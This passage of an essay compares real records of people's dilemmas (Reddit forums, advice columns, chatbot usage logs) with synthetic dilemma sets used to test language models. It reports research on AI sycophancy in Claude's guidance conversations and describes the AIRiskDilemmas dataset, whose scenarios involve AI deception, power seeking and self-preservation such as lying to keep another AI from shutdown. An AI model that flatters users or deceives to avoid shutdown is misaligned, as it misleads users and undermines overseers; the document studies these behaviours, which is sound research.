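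The frequencies of the types in this sample correlated at 0.73 with those on AITA. Relational transgression, relational omission and relational demand were among the four most common types in both, but unintended harm was the most common in the survey, ahead of relational transgression. Privacy violation appeared in more than 10% of the accounts, over four times its share on AITA.

The correlation of 0.73 shows that types common on AITA also tend to be common among survey respondents. This is good evidence that the forum's concerns aren't peculiar to Reddit. The correlation is calculated from only 29 data points, one for each type, so it is less precise than the hundreds of thousands of posts might suggest. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.50 to 0.87. The AITA frequencies account for about half of the variation in the survey frequencies (0.73² ≈ 0.53).

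Even a perfect correlation would not show that the shares agree. If each type's share in a survey were half its share on AITA plus 8 percentage points, relational transgression would fall from 44.2% to 30.1%, and privacy violation would rise from 2.3% to about 9.2%. The correlation would still be exactly 1, because multiplying all the shares by the same positive number, or adding the same amount to each, does not change it. A researcher who needs weights has to compare the shares themselves.

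Some of the difference between the two records may come from who labelled them, since people labelled every survey account and a classifier labelled most of the posts. The gap in privacy violations is unlikely to be due to chance. At AITA's rate, the survey would have contained about 12, but it contained more than 50.

The survey also asked different people nearly the same question, so both records would rarely include a conflict in which nobody fears being in the wrong, such as a choice between two good jobs in different cities. The researchers found that 98.6% of the survey accounts fitted at least one of the types they had drawn up from AITA posts very well. This is not decisive, because a type as broad as hurting someone by accident will fit stories from almost anywhere.

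### Where the conflicts happen

Nguyen and colleagues identified 47 topics that, unlike the 29 types, distinguish a broken promise about a wedding from one about a loan. They used software to sort 102,998 AITA posts into 70 clusters by shared words. They then read sample posts from each cluster to name it, merged clusters with the same name, and set aside three that had no clear theme.

They tested the names on 285 people, who saw a post and chose the topics that described it. For posts that the software hadn't used to form the clusters, 82% of the answers included at least one of the two topics the software ranked highest. People who had no part in naming the topics can therefore recognise them.

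Nguyen and colleagues conclude that most posts combine at least two topics. When people could choose from the software's top four topics, they picked 1.75 on average. When two of the four were random topics instead, the average fell to 1.43, so at most about half of the answers named more than one topic. Combinations are clearly common, but the conclusion that most posts have them depends on how many plausible topics people are shown.

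The topic combinations may be the most useful part of the study for anyone checking a synthetic set. Some are predictable, such as race with jokes or children with religion. Others, such as restaurants with music, occur together more often than expected by chance, although neither topic sounds like a moral issue. Of the 1,081 possible pairs of the 47 topics, only 33 had no posts and 396 had at least 50. The forum offers some evidence of which pairs cause trouble, which someone designing a grid for a model to fill would otherwise have to guess.

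It also offers some evidence about which dilemmas are rare. None of the 47 topics covers the medical dilemmas familiar from television dramas. The researchers attribute this to how rarely such dilemmas arise in daily life, but people who face them may also seek advice somewhere other than AITA.

### Decisions still to be made

Most AITA posts are about something the writer has already done. Posts that ask what to do next are closer to the dilemmas in most synthetic sets, which end with a choice. Bhatia, van Baal and colleagues (2025) collected more than 100,000 descriptions of such choices for *Computational analysis of 100 K choice dilemmas*. Most came from r/Advice, a general Reddit forum whose rules forbid posts that only seek approval for a decision or feeling.

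A GPT-3.5 model selected the posts with exactly two options and listed three benefits and three drawbacks of each option. An embedding model then scored each option on 207 attributes from earlier psychological research, such as making money, being loyal or avoiding risk, by comparing these reasons with descriptions of the attributes. In a check of 100 posts, participants accepted about 96% of GPT-3.5's descriptions of the options and 90% of its reasons.

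This method records what people would give up by choosing one option over the other. Many choices set money or work against relationships. Closeness to family often conflicted with personal growth, such as intellectual development or freedom. Religion and physical health came up relatively rarely. A synthetic set could include all of these values and still miss the conflicts people actually face, for example if it set honesty against kindness in half its dilemmas and hardly ever a career against a marriage.

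The attributes also seem to capture some of what matters to people when they decide. In one experiment, 300 participants imagined themselves in eight of the dilemmas and rated their preference for each option. A simple model based on the attributes explained 24% of the variation in a person's ratings, compared with 14% for randomly generated attributes. The improvement is modest, but the 14% indicates how much a model can appear to explain when it has only eight ratings to fit.

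Bhatia and colleagues also compared r/Advice with a survey of 497 US adults, matched to the population by age, sex and ethnicity, who each described three important choices they had faced. Attribute frequencies in these 1,491 dilemmas had a correlation of 0.90 with those in r/Advice. This is strong evidence that the forum and the survey contain a similar mix of concerns, because a forum for career advice correlated only weakly with three forums about relationships on the same measure.

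This evidence covers only big decisions between two options, because the researchers asked survey participants for those. They also left out posts with more than two options, and the rules of r/Advice exclude some subjects, such as buying a car. Within those limits, the forum may be a better record of dilemmas about sex and romance than the survey. These subjects came up less in the survey, and the researchers suggest that people were less comfortable discussing them there than on an anonymous forum.

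### Letters to columnists

The advice column Dear Abby has appeared in American newspapers since 1956, so its letters can show how people's troubles changed in the decades before Reddit and chatbots. Researchers have used the column in several ways, some of which don't preserve the letters.

*Social Chemistry 101* used only the titles of the letters. Its roughly 104,000 situations also include the titles of AITA posts, 32,000 titles from r/confessions, and 30,000 sentences from a collection of short stories. Crowd workers read each situation and wrote rules of thumb about it, such as that it is rude to run a blender at five in the morning. A title is enough to prompt a rule like that, but it usually omits the details that made the decision hard. Nearly a third of the situations come from stories, so the dataset is also a poor guide to how often situations arise in real life.

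The Pudding's *30 Years of American Anxieties* (2018) analysed more than 20,000 advice-column letters from the mid-1980s to 2017. Some worries appeared steadily over the decades, including dating, doubts about one's sexuality and marrying someone of a different religion. But letters about HIV and AIDS were far more common in the 1980s than later, while questions about a partner's online pornography increased as the internet spread, and questions about transgender issues became more frequent in the 2010s. The weights in any reference distribution therefore depend on the period it covers, and pooling all the letters would average across several periods.

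The analysis is a better guide to which conflicts occur than to how often they occur. The Pudding chose three subjects (sex, religion and LGBTQ issues) and found letters by searching for keywords, so it doesn't show what share of the whole column each kind of conflict makes up. mac-stat's *Dear Abby codebook* documents a version of the data that others can analyse, with mood scores its compilers added for each letter.

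Anyone who uses the Dear Abby letters will have to remove those that don't describe a dilemma. *One Hundred Years of Advice*, which compares Dear Abby with Dorothy Dix's earlier column, found that many of Abby's correspondents were older adults who wrote to give other readers advice. Dix's correspondents tended to be younger and to want advice about relationships.

Other researchers have used columns to test a model's answers, because each letter comes with a reply from an experienced adviser. *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) used letters from The Ethicist, a *New York Times* column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, 900 people rated advice on 50 of the column's dilemmas and found GPT-4o's more moral, trustworthy,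 thoughtful and accurate than Appiah's, and about equally nuanced.

Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, object that some of those letters may have been in GPT-4o's training data. They tested GPT-4 on 20 letters published after its release. Participants who didn't know which advice came from the model preferred the model's advice in 57% of their choices.

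Fifty letters, or twenty, are too few to estimate how common different conflicts are, and neither study set out to do so. Their use of the column shows that human records also let researchers compare a model's advice with a reply someone actually gave, which a synthetic dilemma lacks unless someone commissions one. Wei, Tay and Anderson (2025) also made this kind of comparison when they asked experts to compare models' advice with the most popular replies on Reddit.

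Old letters and posts in the training data are a serious problem for tests of advice, because a model may repeat the published answer. They are less of a problem for checking what a synthetic set contains, because a realistic range of conflicts is still realistic if the model learned it from Dear Abby.

### Why one model can't check another

Asking a second model what is missing from a synthetic set would be cheaper than using real dilemmas, but it would work poorly if models share the same gaps. There is some evidence that models draw on a narrower range of values than people do. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Nozza and colleagues, 2026) compared the reasons that models and people gave for their verdicts on the same conflicts.

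Their Moral Dilemma Dataset began with 22,451 AITA posts from the second half of 2024. GPT-4o-mini retold each post without the forum's usual phrases, so that models would be less likely to remember the verdict or side with the writer. The researchers kept only the 7.2% of retellings that GPT-4o-mini never recognised as AITA material. This left 1,618 dilemmas, with 51,776 judgements from Reddit users. The selection suits a test of judgement, but it favours the posts that least resemble the rest of the forum, so the dataset is a poor source of weights.

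Ten models then judged each dilemma as many times as people had, giving a reason each time. Software extracted the values from all the reasons, and the researchers sorted them into 60 categories drawn from both the models' and the people's answers.

| Value | Share of models' mentions | Share of people's mentions |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 22.3% | 5.5% |
| Care | 12.7% | 3.9% |
| Well-being | 10.9% | 2.2% |
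| Respect | 7.8% | 4.2% |
| Compassion | 6.6% | 4.5% |
| Ten most common values in each group | 81.6% | 35.2% |

Models and people shared nine of their ten most common values, but the models relied far more heavily on the popular ones and mentioned others, such as inclusivity, convenience and communication, less often than people did.

These figures concern reasons given for verdicts, and Russo and colleagues didn't ask the models to write dilemmas. A model that explains most of its verdicts by autonomy might still write about jealousy or table manners if instructed to. The result makes it more likely that a synthetic set is narrow, but only comparing the dilemmas themselves can show whether a particular set is.

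The comparison may also exaggerate the gap. Reddit users had read the full posts, while the models saw abstracted retellings with fewer details to comment on. Dozens of people replied to each post, so their reasons were probably more varied than one person's would be if asked dozens of times. This second difference matters less for synthetic sets, because they differ from letters in the same way: a thousand letters have about a thousand authors, while a thousand synthetic dilemmas may have only one.

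Using several models together brought their answers only slightly closer to people's judgements. Russo and colleagues compared the share of people who found the writer's behaviour acceptable with the share of model answers rating it acceptable. The average difference was 0.25 for the best individual models and 0.22 for all the models together. On the most divisive dilemmas, it was 0.34 for the GPT models and about 0.3 for the whole group.

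Information from people made a larger difference. The researchers identified the values people tended to mention on each topic and put samples of them into the models' instructions. By their measure, this improved the match with human judgements by 64.3% and increased the variety of values by 13.1%. Someone writing a synthetic set could try the same approach, using the forum to choose values for the dilemmas before the model writes them.

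## The case for records of what people ask AI assistants

People don't take the same conflicts to a forum as to an AI assistant, so a forum can be a good record of people's conflicts and still be the wrong yardstick for the assistant. As in the example of the 100 letters, an assistant's average advice depends on how often each kind of conflict reaches it. To measure how often, researchers need a record of what people ask the assistant, and letters to a newspaper are only a substitute.

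AITA is a poor substitute for usage logs on some subjects. None of the 47 topics that Nguyen and colleagues found there covers medical dilemmas. *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that health and wellness is the most common subject on which people ask Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, for personal guidance. It accounts for 27% of such requests, compared with 12% for relationships. Many of the health questions probably involve no value conflict, but a synthetic set that matched AITA's mix of topics would contain few of those that do.

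Forum users want a verdict or advice, but people can also ask an assistant to act, for example by writing a false excuse to an employer. The assistant then has to choose between helping the user and being honest with the employer. Readers of an advice column never face that choice, so conflicts of this kind could be common in usage logs and missing from every forum.

Usage logs may also contain conflicts that nobody thought to test. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) point out in *Clio* that tests written in advance cover only the problems someone thought to look for. Forum posts have the same advantage over invented dilemmas, but they can't show what is peculiar to conversations with an assistant.

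### Studying conversations without reading them

Clio is Anthropic's tool for privacy-preserving analysis. Suppose a user writes that she has hidden a gambling debt from her sister and asks whether to confess. The analysis has five steps:

1. A model reads each conversation in a sample and answers set questions about it, such as what the user wants. Its instructions tell it to omit private details, so the answer here might be "advice on whether to reveal a debt to a relative".
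2. An embedding model and a standard algorithm called *k*-means sort similar answers into groups. Other questions about confessing to relatives should end up in the same group.
3. The software discards any group with too few conversations or too few different users.
4. A model reads examples from each remaining group and writes a title and a description, again without private details.
5. A model audits the descriptions and removes every group whose description still contains private information.

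The software also arranges the groups into a hierarchy, from a few dozen broad categories to thousands of narrow ones. Researchers see only the titles, descriptions and totals. Tamkin and colleagues define private information to include anything that could identify a village of 100 people.

In a test on 19,476 model-written conversations with known topics, Clio assigned 94% to the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. Real conversations are probably messier, so its accuracy on them may be lower. In an audit of 5,000 real conversations, none of the final groups contained private information. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49, so researchers can afford very large samples.

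These tests covered the topics of conversations and don't establish that a model can also recognise values or bad advice. In its *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026), Anthropic also warns against using the size of a group to measure how common something is, because two runs on the same conversations will produce different groups. It recommends having the model sort conversations into fixed categories to measure prevalence, and using the open-ended groups to see what each category contains. For a reference distribution, the open-ended groups therefore help to establish which conflicts to include, and the fixed categories supply the weights. Some conflicts will be missing, since the third step removes rare ones.

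Until recently, only Anthropic's staff could choose the questions. The company has since renamed the tool Anthropic Insights and let three outside groups design studies of about 250,000 conversations each (Anthropic, *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude*, 2026). The Stanford University group found that in over half of the conversations it studied, people handed the assistant a consequential task, meaning one that affects other people or is hard to undo. Earlier research had suggested that people mostly keep such tasks for themselves. None of the three groups studied dilemmas, but the arrangement would let someone do so without access to the conversations.

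### What people want guidance on

For its study of personal guidance, Anthropic drew 1 million conversations from March and April 2026. Filtering for unique users left about 639,000. A classifier then picked out 37,657 of these (about 6%) in which people asked what they should do in their personal lives. A question like "Should I tell my boss?" would qualify. Requests for facts or for opinions on general questions didn't count, which presumably excludes "Is lying wrong?"

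Anthropic sorted the requests into nine domains, which covered 98% of them. Besides health and relationships, the largest were career (26%) and personal finance (11%), and these four together account for 76%. The earlier example of total variation distance uses these as the real shares.

The sources disagree on one of the nine domains. Anthropic's post includes ethics, along with personal development, law, parenting and spirituality. *How People are Figuring Out Life With Claude* (Dogra, 2026) lists the labels on the study's chart, which has consumer questions instead of ethics. ThePrint's *Asking Claude for health or legal tips?* (2026) lists the same nine domains as the chart. None of the three sources gives a share for ethics.

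Even an exact figure for the share of conversations about ethics would be a poor estimate of how many requests involve a value conflict, because Anthropic assigned each conversation to its most prominent topic. Someone who asks whether to turn down a promotion to stay near a sick parent has a value conflict, but the request would probably count as a career question.

Many of the requests are serious. Automated graders rated the stakes as high or extremely high for 94% of legal questions and about 80% of those on parenting, health and finance, according to ThePrint. Some users told Claude that they had turned to AI because they couldn't reach or afford a professional. Usage logs may therefore be a better source than forums for the high-stakes cases that *CLASH* calls for. But a high-stakes question, such as one about the right dose of a medicine, doesn't always involve a conflict between values.

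### From real conversations to synthetic scenarios

The guidance study also shows how the weights are useful. Anthropic used a classifier to look for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users or praise them when they need a frank answer, and found it in 9% of guidance conversations. The rate was highest for spirituality, at 38%, followed by relationships, at 25%.

Relationships made up 12% of the requests, and 25% of those conversations were sycophantic. That is 3% of the total and a third of all the sycophantic conversations in the sample, so Anthropic concentrated on relationships. Spirituality made up less than 5% of the requests, and sycophantic conversations about it were less than 2% of the total. A test with the same number of dilemmas in every domain would have made spirituality look like the worst problem.

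It also found that users pushed back against Claude in 21% of the conversations about relationships, compared with an average of 15% in the other domains. Some criticised Claude's first assessment, and others supplied a lot of one-sided detail. Across guidance conversations, Claude was sycophantic in 18% of those where users pushed back and 9% of those where they didn't.

Anthropic built these patterns into synthetic scenarios for training new models. Claude wrote two responses to each scenario, and a separate copy of Claude graded them against the company's written principles for Claude's behaviour. The scenarios were invented, but the ways users applied pressure came from the log. Most synthetic dilemma sets leave out this pressure because they end once the model has made its choice. ThePrint reports that real conversations about relationships last 22 turns on average.

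Anthropic tested whether newer models were less sycophantic by using real conversations in which earlier models had been sycophantic. Users had shared these conversations through a feedback button. Anthropic gave each new model the first part of a conversation, presented the earlier answers as the model's own, and graded what it wrote next. Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about relationships half as often as Opus 4.6, and it also improved in other domains.

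Anthropic doesn't claim to know how much the scenarios contributed, because much else had changed between the two models. It also didn't train a comparable model on scenarios drawn from a forum, which would have tested whether the log was the better source. The study does show that a company can base synthetic scenarios on private conversations without copying them. Anthropic staff quoted by the programmer Simon Willison describe a similar procedure for making Claude less prone to refuse harmless requests, in which they looked only at the topics of conversations and then had new examples written on those topics.

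### Which values appear in the log

Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025), in *Values in the Wild*, used Clio to look for values instead of topics. They sampled 700,000 Claude conversations from one week in February 2025. A model rated how much subjective judgement each required, and the researchers kept the 308,210 (44%) in the upper half of the scale. These include many requests that are not dilemmas, such as planning a holiday in Italy or a workout routine.

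A model then named the values in each conversation, using at most four words for each. For Claude, it counted values that the answers stated or implied. For example, if a user complained about a job that didn't suit them and Claude suggested reshaping the role, that could count as personal agency. For users, it counted only the values they stated, because Huang and colleagues thought that guessing at the rest would intrude on users' privacy. The analysis produced 3,307 different AI values and 2,483 human values.

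| Users' values | Share of conversations | Claude's values | Share of conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authenticity | 3.8% | Helpfulness | 23.4% |
| Efficiency | 2.6% | Professionalism | 22.9% |
| Clarity | 2.2% | Transparency | 17.4% |
| Professionalism | 1.5% | Clarity | 16.6% |
| Directness | 1.5% | Thoroughness | 14.3% |
| Thoroughness | 1.5% | Efficiency | 6.6% |
| Clear communication | 1.4% | Technical excellence | 6.1% |
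| Accuracy | 1.4% | Authenticity | 6.0% |
| Simplicity | 1.3% | Analytical rigor | 5.5% |
| Precision | 1.0% | Accuracy | 5.3% |

The users' shares are lower partly because of the stricter counting rule, under which 54.9% of the conversations contained no human value at all.

Huang and colleagues see the results as a reason to distrust tests that take their values from psychology. Practical and epistemic values, such as efficiency and accuracy, made up more than half of the values Claude expressed, and few of the psychological lists they examined include epistemic values such as logical coherence. This is a fair objection to using such lists to describe everything an assistant does, but it has less force against dilemma sets, because a wish for clear prose seldom causes anyone a serious dilemma. Even authenticity, which sounds like a moral ideal, appeared most often in requests for marketing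 copy, fiction and career materials.

Values more typical of dilemmas are among the many rare ones on the list. Three quarters of the AI values, including filial piety, each occurred in less than 0.04% of the conversations (fewer than about 125). By the 3/*p* rule, a random sample would need about 7,500 subjective conversations to have a 95% chance of including a value that occurs in 0.04% of them. Chiu and colleagues' cut-off for GPT-4's values, about 0.2% of dilemmas, would remove at least three quarters of the values in Claude's log.

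However, the tail is partly a product of the labelling. A model that makes up its own labels will produce near-synonyms. For example, "clarity" and "clear communication" are both among the ten most common human values. Huang and colleagues reduced the 3,307 AI value labels to 266 clusters by grouping similar values. Other researchers have since used the list to seed synthetic scenarios.

### Why a list of values is not a list of conflicts

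A log of values can't serve directly as the reference distribution for a dilemma set, because how often each value appears doesn't determine how often values conflict. If honesty appears in 100 of 1,000 conversations and kindness in 80, the two might appear together in anywhere from 0 to 80 conversations. Even when they appear together, they may not conflict, since the honest thing to say can also be the kind one. To count conflicts, researchers have to know which values were at stake in each conversation and whether they favoured different options.

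Clio's results are totals, so nobody can work this out from them. By default, Huang and colleagues could relate only two features of the conversations at a time, such as the user's values and Claude's. Comparing those two showed that Claude tends to respond with honesty and ethical integrity to users who value deception. But that is a disagreement between the user and the assistant, and the user may not have been torn.

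*Values in the Wild* comes closest to counting conflicts when it classifies how Claude responded to users' values. Claude supported those values in 42.7% of the subjective conversations, acknowledged them neutrally in 9.6%, and resisted them in 5.4%. In another 6.6% it reframed them, accepting the user's concern but suggesting another way of looking at it. The remaining conversations had no clear values for Claude to respond to. In total, Claude reframed or resisted users' values in about 37,000 conversations.

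Claude's resistance to a user is a poor sign that the conversation involves a dilemma. The strongest form of resistance occurred in 3.0% of conversations, typically when users wanted harmful or unethical content and expressed values such as rule-breaking. Reframing is a more promising sign, because it was most typical of conversations about mental health and relationships. Users in those conversations often valued honesty or self-improvement, and Claude tended to respond with values such as emotional validation.

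Counting these responses would still miss many dilemmas. If a user can't decide between two good options and Claude helps her think them through, the conversation probably counts as support. The share of conversations with a value conflict could therefore be higher or lower than the combined 12%.

A more direct method would be to have the model identify which two considerations, if any, the user has to choose between in each conversation. The model must be able to answer "none", because Anthropic warns that when a question requires an answer for every conversation, Claude will give one even if the conversation offers no basis for it. Without that option, the model might label every request for a holiday plan as a conflict between adventure and thrift.

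### Counting conflicts in a public log

Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026), in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, counted conflicts using WildChat, a public log of 1,039,785 conversations with ChatGPT from April 2023 to May 2024 (*Invisible failures in human-AI interactions*, 2026). Users agreed to have their conversations collected anonymously in return for free access. Because the text is public, researchers can also use real messages as test questions instead of synthetic ones. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) is one such test, and many of its questions come from people who mention loneliness or distress.

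Poole and Jahanbakhsh sampled 10,000 English messages, each the first in its conversation. GPT-4o-mini classified 92 of them, or 0.9%, as requests for personal advice. It then rated the relevance of 19 values to each request as absent, partial or central. The values come from a theory by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, who sorted them into four groups: openness to change, conservation, self-enhancement and self-transcendence. A request counted as a value tension if at least two values from different groups were central to it. Of the 92 requests, 23 met this definition, or 25%, with a 95% confidence interval from 17% to 35%.

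These 23 requests are 0.23% of the 10,000 messages, which implies about 2,300 dilemmas per million first messages. The estimate is rough because there are so few cases, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1,500 to 3,450 per million.

At this rate, the 478,498 English conversations in WildChat would contain about 1,100 dilemmas, fewer than the 1,360 in *DailyDilemmas*. To find a kind of conflict that makes up 1% of all conflicts, researchers need a sample of about 300 conflicts, which would mean searching some 130,000 first messages. A company that receives millions of messages a day can do this easily, but forums remain a much richer source for everyone else.

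Poole and Jahanbakhsh consider their estimate conservative because it leaves out conflicts that emerge later in a conversation or in requests for help with a task. It probably leaves out the user who wants a false excuse for an employer, since that user is asking for help with a task.

Their definition could also produce both false positives and false negatives. Two values from different groups can favour the same option, as when a job offers both freedom and security, but the request would still count as a tension. The definition also misses conflicts within a group. Schwartz's theory places both caring for others and being dependable in self-transcendence, so a person who has to break a promise to one friend to help another may have no value tension by this definition, though most people would call it a dilemma.

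### Why 0.9% and 6% can both be right

The share of advice requests in WildChat is less than a sixth of the share of guidance conversations in Anthropic's sample, partly because Poole and Jahanbakhsh looked only at first messages. Someone may begin by asking what a lease says about moving out early and only later ask whether to leave a flatmate who can't afford the rent alone.

Another reason is that Anthropic filtered its sample for unique users, whereas the WildChat estimate counts every message, even when many come from the same person. Suppose nine people each start one conversation, and a tenth starts 91 to get prompts for an image generator. If one of the nine wants advice, requests for advice make up about 1% of the conversations but come from 10% of the users. Tamkin and colleagues did find many requests for image prompts in WildChat, and *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) cites research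 showing that heavy users dominate WildChat more than they dominate a random sample of Microsoft Copilot conversations.

WildChat and the guidance study also differ in their users and period. Anthropic describes WildChat as skewed towards casual and creative use, and WildChat's conversations are two to three years older than those in the guidance study. People may have become more willing to ask a chatbot about their lives since then.

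The definition can change the figure considerably even for the same assistant. In an earlier study, from June 2025, Anthropic classified 2.9% of conversations with Claude as arising from emotional or psychological needs. That category includes companionship and romantic roleplay, which aren't requests for guidance, but leaves out most questions about money or a contract. Running the same classifier on WildChat and a sample of Claude conversations would show how much of the gap is due to definitions.

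For building a reference distribution, the number of conflicts in each log matters more than the difference between the two rates. If a quarter of the 37,657 guidance conversations also involved a value conflict, Anthropic's sample would contain about 9,400 conflicts, nearly seven times the number of dilemmas in *DailyDilemmas*. This is only an order-of-magnitude guess, because the one-quarter rate comes from 92 messages to a different assistant.

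## The case against copying real-world frequencies

A synthetic dilemma set with the same frequencies as a forum or usage log would consist mostly of common conflicts. Some researchers think this makes poor use of a test, because they want to know how a model behaves in conflicts that are rare, dangerous or new.

### Rare conflicts with high stakes

The total harm from bad advice on a kind of dilemma depends on how often it comes up, how often the model advises badly and how harmful each mistake is. Suppose that out of every million conversations, 10,000 are about whether to admit disliking a present, and 10 are about whether to keep a friend's secret about a violent partner. If the model advises badly in a tenth of each, and a mistake about the violent partner is a thousand times as harmful, bad advice does the same total harm in both. But a set that copied their frequencies would contain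 a thousand dilemmas about presents for every one about a violent partner.

Even a test that matches real-world frequencies can be too small to include rare conflicts. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, point out that tests usually contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. A conflict that makes up one query in ten million would come up about 100 times in a billion queries, but a random test of 1,000 queries would have a 1 in 10,000 chance of including it.

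The weak point of this argument is that someone has to estimate how much harm a mistake would do. Researchers can count conversations, but they seldom learn what happened to the people who took the advice.

### Looking for faults

If every model gives the same sensible advice on a conflict, including it in a test takes up space and reveals no fault. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, therefore looked for conflicts on which models disagree. They wanted to find contradictions and gaps in model specifications, the documents in which companies set out how their models should behave.

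The researchers started from the 3,307 values that Huang and colleagues had found in Claude's conversations, and drew 150,000 random pairs. For each pair, a model wrote a user's question that forces a trade-off between the two values. It then rewrote the question twice, once with the user leaning strongly towards each value. In one of the rewritten questions, a user who is about to address the board wants a paragraph promising, without caveats, that a move to the cloud will definitely halve IT costs. Claude Opus 4, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3 each wrote about a third of the questions, because models differ in style and in the topics they tend to write about. After the researchers removed refusals and incomplete texts, more than 410,000 scenarios remained.

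This method takes a list of values from the log but doesn't use their frequencies. Helpfulness was more than 500 times as common in the log as filial piety, but each has the same chance of being picked in the random draw, and a value appears in about 91 pairs on average. Because only the values come from the log, the conflicts between them are invented.

Zhang and colleagues used a rule called k-center to remove near-duplicates without losing unusual cases. It starts with one scenario and repeatedly adds the one whose embedding is farthest from those already chosen, until every remaining scenario is close to a chosen one. Suppose 99 scenarios are about white lies to relatives and one is about a nurse whose manager wants a chart falsified. A random sample of ten has only a 10% chance of including the nurse, but k-center selects that scenario first or second. The researchers also multiplied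 the distances by a measure of disagreement between models, which favours the more divisive of two similar scenarios.

To measure disagreement, the researchers had twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answer the questions. For each value, Claude Opus 4 wrote a range of possible answers, from 0 (extremely opposed to it) to 6 (extremely in favour), and the researchers scored the models' answers against this scale. Disagreement is the standard deviation of the twelve scores, using whichever of the two values gives the larger figure. More than 70,000 scenarios showed marked disagreement.

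Disagreement between models was a useful sign of faults in their answers. Three judge models checked answers from five OpenAI models against OpenAI's published specification. By majority vote, the judges found problems with all five answers in 9.7% of the scenarios on which the five models disagreed most, and in 0.7% of those on which they disagreed least. The absolute numbers are less certain, because the judges often differed over what the specification requires. Counting an answer as faulty when any one judge objected raised the 9.7% to 49.4%.

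None of these figures shows how often users meet such cases. The 70,000 scenarios are just under a quarter of the roughly 300,000 that the researchers considered distinct, but that share can't be applied to everyday use, because the pairs were random and most of the questions were deliberately one-sided. A fault found this way might affect thousands of people a day or nobody, so a developer who finds many of them still doesn't know which to fix first.

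### Biased weights

Copying the frequencies of a real record also copies its biases. Privacy violations, for example, were over four times as common in Yudkin and colleagues' survey as on AITA. A set of 1,360 dilemmas would include about 31 about privacy if it matched the forum's share, and at least 136 if it matched the survey's. Both records still show that such conflicts occur. A record can be badly wrong about how common a conflict is and still be good evidence that people have it, so it is a more trustworthy guide to which conflicts occur than to how often they do.

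The set of values being sampled from can be biased too. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that values taken from Claude's conversations favour those that Claude expresses most strongly. A value that matters to users but that Claude never expressed could not be sampled.

Giving every value label an equal chance, instead of using its frequency in the log, also weights some values more than others. If one of Huang and colleagues' clusters of similar values contains 30 near-synonyms and another contains a single label, the first cluster is 30 times as likely to come up. The weights then depend on the vocabulary of the model that did the labelling, which is harder to defend than using the log's frequencies.

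### Conflicts that only AI agents have

Forums and advice columns record people's conflicts, but an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks on its own, can face conflicts that no person has had. In one example, an AI system discovers that another AI has manipulated its test results, but reporting this would halt clinical trials that are helping terminally ill patients.

The example comes from AIRiskDilemmas, a dataset Chiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) built for *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?* They started with 1,040 short questions from an earlier dataset, such as whether a model would lie about another AI's intentions to keep it from being shut off. They used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to expand each question into ten dilemmas in different settings, then randomly chose 3,000 of these. The dilemmas cover seven risky behaviours, including deception, power seeking and self-preservation.

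The set made it possible to compare cases affecting people with cases affecting other AIs, which no record of human conflicts would allow. The researchers ranked 16 values in each group by how often models chose the actions those values supported. Averaged over ten models, justice ranked 6.9 places higher in cases affecting people, and communication ranked 6.3 places higher in cases affecting AIs.

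Since these dilemmas have no real counterparts, Chiu and colleagues tested whether the results predict anything else by comparing 28 models' value rankings with their safety scores on HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests. Models that ranked privacy higher tended to be safer (a correlation of 0.51), and those that ranked care higher tended to be less safe (−0.48). Six of the 16 values had statistically significant correlations, when chance would produce about one. This is some evidence that the dilemmas measure something stable about a model. But HarmBench is also a constructed test, and Kaur found that its prompts have little in common with ordinary queries, so the result may not extend to ordinary use.

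The lack of real records of dilemmas faced by AI agents may be temporary. People already give assistants tasks that affect others, and logs of that work could eventually show how often agents face each kind of dilemma. But those logs would not cover agents more capable than any in use, the kind AIRiskDilemmas is meant to anticipate.

### What counts as broad coverage

Most builders of dilemma sets aim for broad coverage, but they measure it against different lists.

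*D2VBench* (Hao, Cao et al., 2026) started from 158 value concepts that annotators had defined, such as personal safety. Models wrote as many basic situations as they could for each concept and developed them into dilemmas, which people checked and made more complicated. In one, a pesticide dealer faces a ban on the toxic products his family has sold for three generations, while his father opposes any change and other dealers threaten a boycott. The set contains 10,000 scenarios in Chinese, which the paper calls real daily dilemmas although models wrote them.

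Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, used ConflictScope, an existing tool that writes scenarios in which two given values recommend different actions. They took 66 values from Anthropic's constitution for Claude, such as giving honest feedback on creative work and not moralising. Of the 2,145 possible pairs, they dropped 116 because the values were similar, and had a model write 20 scenarios for each of the rest. Quality filters then removed nearly three quarters of the scenarios, leaving 11,188, or about 5.5 per pair.

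| Set | Starting list | Meaning of broad coverage | Scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 3,307 values from a usage log | Random pairs of values, with outliers kept | Over 410,000 |
| D2VBench | 158 value concepts | Dilemmas based on every concept | 10,000 |
| AIRiskDilemmas | 1,040 questions about AI risk | Seven risky behaviours in nine areas of life | 3,000 |
| ConflictScope, as Liu and colleagues used it | 66 values from Anthropic's constitution | Every pair of values that aren't too similar | 11,188 |

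Researchers who want a real-world yardstick can reply that "diverse" has no fixed meaning. Each set is broad when judged by its own list, but none of the lists shows what it leaves out. In D2VBench, health accounts for 1.9% of the dilemmas and peace for 3.3%. In Anthropic's log, 27% of requests for personal guidance were about health. The figures aren't directly comparable, because D2VBench sorts dilemmas by value and Anthropic sorted requests by topic. But a reader who saw only the list of 158 concepts would have no reason to ask whether 1.9% is too low.

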